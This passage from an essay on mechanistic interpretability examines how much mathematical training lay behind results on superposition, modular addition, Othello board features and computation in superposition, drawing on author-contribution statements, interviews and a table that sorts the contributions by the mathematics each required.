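and keep the four numbers −14, 69, −140 and 100. To read feature 3, set $y = 3$. This gives a weighted sum of the stored numbers plus a constant, and the result is 4. The readings for features 2 and 5 are 0, and every other feature's reading is at least 1. The readings of two features therefore add up to 0 only if both are active, so a single threshold computes their AND. Four numbers are enough for two active features, however many features there are, and $2k$ numbers are enough for $k$.

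The code would be useless in a real network, because with ten active features out of 10,000, the stored numbers can be as large as about $10^{80}$, and even a tiny relative error would hide the difference between 0 and 1. But it shows that the much greater widths in the theorems on ANDs depend on storing features as a sum of directions.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this code. Finding it is harder. Li and colleagues cite a theorem from university lecture notes on polytopes (shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions). So it helps to separate what mathematics a result uses, what its authors had studied, and whether someone without that training could have found it.

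Nobody has run a controlled comparison of researchers with and without mathematical training. The evidence is case histories, mostly about people who succeeded, and many leave out what those people had studied. The most useful cases are those where two people had the same idea independently, because the idea then can't have depended on one person's particular background.

### Who did what in the toy-model paper

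The best record is the detailed statement of each author's contributions in Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper. Chris Olah suggested the compression task and Nelson Elhage ran the experiments. Elhage also noticed that the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at certain values as the features became sparser. The calculation only required squaring the weights, adding them up and plotting the result, but he also had to recognize that a flat stretch in the curve was worth explaining.

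Olah then proposed the definition of a feature's dimensionality, and Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer investigated the shapes. The definition is a ratio of dot products, and the hard part was deciding which ratio deserved a name. The authors were self-conscious about definitions in general, and mention a book by Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, on how important it can be to rethink them.

Two other contributions look more like the work of a trained theorist. Martin Wattenberg introduced the version of the problem in which one can calculate the exact loss for chosen weights. Jared Kaplan suggested splitting the loss by how many features are active. Both had also noticed independently that two features in one dimension was the simplest case worth understanding.

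None of this uses more than basic probability and calculus. Kaplan's step, for example, only requires the probability that exactly one feature is active, exactly two, and so on. But looking for the smallest nontrivial case and expanding around the situation where almost nothing happens are habits that people tend to pick up by doing a lot of mathematics or physics, and a list of prerequisites would not include them.

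The connection to compressed sensing did require specialist knowledge, though access to the right expert can evidently replace some training. Schiefer and Dawn Drain clarified the connection, and the group also consulted outside experts, including Piotr Indyk, who had helped prove the lower bound that the paper's theorem relies on.

Compressed sensing also has sharp phase changes, between problems where recovery almost always succeeds and problems where it almost always fails. Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance to their own phase diagrams "suspicious", but could not see how to connect the two. The phase changes in compressed sensing concern the recovery of a whole list, while theirs concern what happens to a single feature. After publication, readers pointed out further connections to earlier work. Elhage and colleagues listed these, but said they did not understand that work well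 enough to review it in detail.

The statement describes what people did but not what they had studied, so we can't tell from it how much any of them relied on a degree.

### What outside readers added

The comments from outside researchers that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper show that its experiments were not hard to repeat. A research intern and a PhD student were among those who repeated them, and two OpenAI researchers reported that doing so took very little trouble.

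Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, using a derivation he describes as mathematically simple but long-winded. He treats the chance that a feature is exactly zero as a spike in its probability distribution, and he removes the ReLU by integrating only over the region where its input is positive. Both techniques are standard, so the work required patience more than advanced theory. He found a solution that the original authors hadn't realized was possible with independent features.

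Fred Zhang's explanation of why the dimensionalities add up to about $m$ is a different kind of contribution. He worked in a theory group, where leverage scores are a familiar tool. For anyone who knows what they are, the key fact about them has a one-line proof. Let $M = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top$, and suppose that the feature directions span all $m$ dimensions. The leverage score of feature $i$ is then $w_i^\top M^{-1} w_i$, and the total is

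$$\sum_i w_i^\top M^{-1} w_i = \mathrm{tr}\Big(M^{-1}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M) = m.$$

This is undergraduate linear algebra, but sixteen authors had published the pattern without an explanation. They did not know that their quantity was close to one that other people had already studied. Zhang also pointed out that leverage scores coincide with what Olah had called maximal data dimensionality in a comment on a follow-up paper. So someone could find the right quantity without knowing its standard name, although knowing the name gives access to existing theorems.

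Neel Nanda commented on a case with even simpler mathematics. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations contained the state of the board. A small nonlinear network could read out whether each square was black, white or empty, but a linear probe could not. This looked like serious evidence against the idea that networks store features along directions.

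Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Nanda independently had the same idea and tested it. He found that the model represents whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can easily recover this.

Simple arithmetic explains the earlier failure. If $c$ is the color of a piece ($+1$ for black, $-1$ for white) and $t$ is the player to move, with the same convention, then the model stores the product $s = ct$. A direction that indicates black when black is to move therefore indicates white one move later. Recovering the color requires computing $c = st$, and a weighted sum can't multiply $s$ by $t$.

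Nanda then changed the stored board by moving the activations along these directions, and the model played moves that were legal on the altered board. The whole argument needs linear algebra and a variable that is $+1$ or $-1$. The difficult step was questioning whether "black" and "white" were the right categories, since they are the obvious ones to a person looking at the board.

### How Nanda found the waves

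A mathematics degree seems most likely to have helped with modular addition. Nanda finished one at Cambridge in about 2020, according to his interview in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023). He described the discovery on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast.

Nanda chose the problem because it looked unusually tractable, with tiny networks and a clearly defined task. Tom Lieberum, one of his co-authors, found that even a one-layer transformer would grok, and that they could simplify it further by removing some standard components. Nanda then studied the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, and spent another week or two refining his account. He had not expected Fourier transforms, and although he now finds it obvious that a network would add this way, he says it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

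The algorithm uses two identities from school trigonometry, so it is less advanced than it sounds. The network doesn't have to learn the sine function in general, because for each frequency it needs the sine and cosine at only 113 points, which the embedding can store as a table. Nanda told The Inside View that people who are amazed that the network discovered trigonometry tend to overlook this. The surprising part is that training led the network to use those particular values.

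A person has to rewrite the weights in the Fourier basis to recognize the algorithm, and someone who has encountered Fourier analysis is more likely to try that. The circle that Power and colleagues had plotted was also a public clue.

Nanda knows of a researcher at DeepMind who found the same algorithm independently. He takes this as a sign that finding it didn't depend on a flash of inspiration, and that others working on the problem could reasonably have converged on it. That seems right, but he doesn't mention what the other researcher had studied, so the example doesn't show that someone without mathematical training would have found the algorithm.

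His description of how he works suggests that a mathematics degree helps by supplying possible guesses, such as the Fourier basis. He sometimes starts with a hypothesis and looks for confirmation, and sometimes tries to disprove one that is going suspiciously well. But he says he does his most productive work when he is confused and plots things that might be informative. Even then, he thinks it helps to have a few competing guesses, because a person with no expectations can't notice when a result is surprising.

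### A puzzle for a party

Nanda's method also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, but he had no idea how a network could learn to combine shuffles of five objects. When he raised the question at a party, two people thought representation theory was probably involved, and one of them later sent him a first draft of an algorithm. That draft became the matrix account that Chughtai and colleagues published in 2023.

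Specialized knowledge clearly made a difference here. Representation theory is usually an advanced undergraduate or graduate subject, and someone who had never heard of it would have been unlikely to guess that the network multiplied 4 × 4 matrices. But Nanda only needed to state the puzzle clearly to people who might know the answer.

Later work gave less support to the advanced theory. Stander and colleagues explained the neurons with cosets, which students meet in a first course on group theory. In the 2023 interview, Nanda said he had heard of a fairly compelling rebuttal that he had not yet read, and that the algorithm might be wrong. A later account explained the evidence on both sides using both representations and cosets.

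Representation theory quickly led to a hypothesis that was partly right, but it also made that hypothesis look more convincing than it should have, because the formula for the scores fitted so well. Nanda told AXRP that in several projects he mentored, a beautiful hypothesis had likewise turned out to be wrong or to miss a simpler, uglier explanation.

### Where specialists were hard to replace

The work on computation in superposition requires more mathematical training, because much of it is about what any possible network can or can't do. Researchers could not establish a lower bound like Adler and Shavit's by training networks, however many.

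The basic counting argument is elementary and requires little more than logarithms, but the complete result also uses error-correcting codes and complexity theory.

Li and colleagues needed still more specialized tools. Their main results use the theory of Gaussian extremes, which describes the largest of many normally distributed values. They start with an exact description of how the readings of all features vary together. This description is a special case of results by Andrew Barron and Antony Joseph on codes for sending messages over noisy channels. Those codes, which communication engineers had already named sparse superposition codes, also add up a few vectors from a long list.

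Li and colleagues also used this theory to run experiments that would otherwise have been impossible. In their most extreme simulation, the number of features had 193 digits, so no computer could have generated a direction for each. They didn't need the directions because, given the length of the stored vector, the readings of the inactive features are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and with a cutoff of 1.5 only the largest of them matters for the AND of an active and an inactive feature.

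The largest of $N$ draws is below $x$ with probability $F(x)^N$, where $F(x)$ is the probability that a single draw is below $x$. A computer can therefore pick a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, solve $F(x) = U^{1/N}$ for $x$, and get the largest draw directly. The amount of computation per trial depends on the number of active features, not on the total number of features.

Someone without training in probability would probably need to work with someone who has it to do this. Lawrence Chan co-wrote the papers on modular addition, on shuffles, and on computation in superposition (Hänni and colleagues), which use very different amounts of mathematics. Nanda described him in 2023 as a former PhD student at Berkeley who had worked at two AI safety organizations. That description doesn't show what Chan's training contributed, but his work on all three papers suggests that the experimental and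 theoretical parts of the field are not separate communities.

### Sorting the contributions

The table groups the main examples by the hardest thing each one required. The last column is a judgment based on the case histories.

| What it took | Contributions | Could someone without the training have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra, calculus and basic probability | The compression task; the definition of dimensionality; the loss split by active features; the exact two-feature solution; the Othello features | Very likely. Different people reached some of these ideas separately |
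| Recognizing a known structure | Leverage scores; waves in modular addition; matrices for shuffles; discrete logarithms for multiplication | Sometimes, after a long search or by asking the right person |
| Specialist theory | The compressed-sensing limit on the toy model; the comparison of polygons by Chen and colleagues; the exact widths for ANDs | Unlikely without a specialist to work with |
| Proof of a general limit | The lower bounds of Garg and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit | Perhaps the simplest counting argument, but probably not the full theorems |

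The boundaries between the rows are rough. Zhang's explanation belongs with the recognized structures because of how he found it, but its proof would fit in the first row. The polynomial code for ANDs is a similar case.

### How much mathematics should a newcomer learn?

In the best-known advice, *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith write that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need. Both worked on the modular-addition paper. The mathematics they list is linear algebra, basic probability, and enough calculus to understand gradients and the chain rule.

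Nanda and Smith put the most emphasis on a few ideas in linear algebra, especially that a vector space need not have one natural set of axes. This idea explains how neurons can look polysemantic without superposition, and why the weights of a network that adds numbers look like noise until someone rewrites them as waves. Nanda and Smith want people to start experimenting and learn the rest as they need it.

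Tensor products are a good test of this advice. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper Nanda helped write, uses them and introduced much of the field's vocabulary for transformers. He considers the paper excellent but thinks most people don't understand it. Several people told him it made no sense to them until they watched his recorded explanation.

The notation looks harder than the idea. An attention head moves information between positions in the text and also transforms the vectors that it moves. Put the activations in a table $H$ with one row for each position. If $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ is the matrix that transforms the vectors, the head's output is $AHV$. When a second head reads the output of the first, and we hold the attention weights fixed, the result is

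$$A_2(A_1 H V_1)V_2 = (A_2A_1)\,H\,(V_1V_2).$$

The two heads together behave like a single head with attention weights $A_2A_1$ and matrix $V_1V_2$. Tensor notation represents each head as a single object, $A \otimes V$, but ordinary matrix multiplication gives the same conclusion.

Nanda and Smith's list of mathematics does not include tensor products. They mention tensors only in their programming advice, where they strongly recommend two tools that make it harder to multiply arrays of numbers along the wrong dimensions.

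At least one successful researcher learned tensor product notation only when he needed it. In *Understanding the Tensor Product Formulation in Transformer Circuits* (2021), Tom Lieberum admits that he had forgotten almost everything he once knew about tensor products. He later co-wrote the modular-addition paper. *Graphical Tensor Notation for Interpretability*, much of which is adapted from a physics PhD thesis, argues by contrast that it is important to understand tensor operations easily, because deep learning consists almost entirely of them. It proposes drawing them as diagrams, so that readers can see the overall structure without getting lost in the indices.

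The underlying concept is more useful than the notation. A reply to Lieberum's post explains it by comparing functions like $ax + by$, which add contributions from two inputs, with functions like $axy$, which multiply them. The same distinction explains the nine-term formulas for neurons that add modulo 113. At one frequency, a neuron can use three functions of the first number (a constant, a cosine and a sine) and three of the second. Multiplying each of the first three by each of the second three gives nine terms.

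On AXRP, Nanda called it wild that a cluster of a hundred or more neurons contained only nine independent patterns. Someone used to thinking in tensor products would expect nine, from 3 × 3, but people without that background can still find the nine terms by examining the neurons, as Nanda and colleagues did.

Nanda's doubts about theory go beyond notation. He told The Inside View that people who come to AI safety through abstract arguments often build elegant theories on toy models and never check them in real language models. He had long thought of AI alignment as a remote subject in which people proved useless theorems. He then tried theoretical work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and did two other internships, but none of them suited him. Interpretability attracted him because a handful of people seemed to be getting real answers by looking inside networks, and because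 he enjoyed it.

Others also came from more abstract work. Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI, an institute known for agent foundations (the abstract theory of rational agents), when he worked on toy models with Schiefer and Adam Jermyn. Jermyn had come from an astrophysics center. They found a way to train small networks whose neurons each had a single meaning, and saw signs that, at least in some cases, this might not reduce performance.

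Nanda also gives an example that favors theory. He says he would have expected the toy models of superposition to fail because they were too far removed from real networks, and that he was wrong. The core of that project used no advanced mathematics, but the work did require people to take an artificial problem seriously for its own sake.

His advice is probably right for most people who want to reverse engineer networks. The contributions in the first row of the table are among the most influential in the field, and a person can learn the mathematics behind them in months. But it would be bad if everyone followed his advice, because several of the field's results would have come later or not at all if nobody in it had known about leverage scores, representation theory or Gaussian extremes, or had known whom to ask. Someone who already has such training, and who also checks their ideas against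 trained networks, has an advantage that is hard for others to acquire.

AI has begun to change which parts of this work require training. Li and colleagues disclose that they developed the original ideas and wrote the first draft themselves, then used AI tools to help check the mathematics and fill in routine proof steps. Researchers who can state a plausible theorem therefore need less practice at writing out every detail of its proof. They still have to decide which theorem is worth proving and whether its assumptions resemble a real network. The important decision Li and colleagues made was to compare two standards of success.
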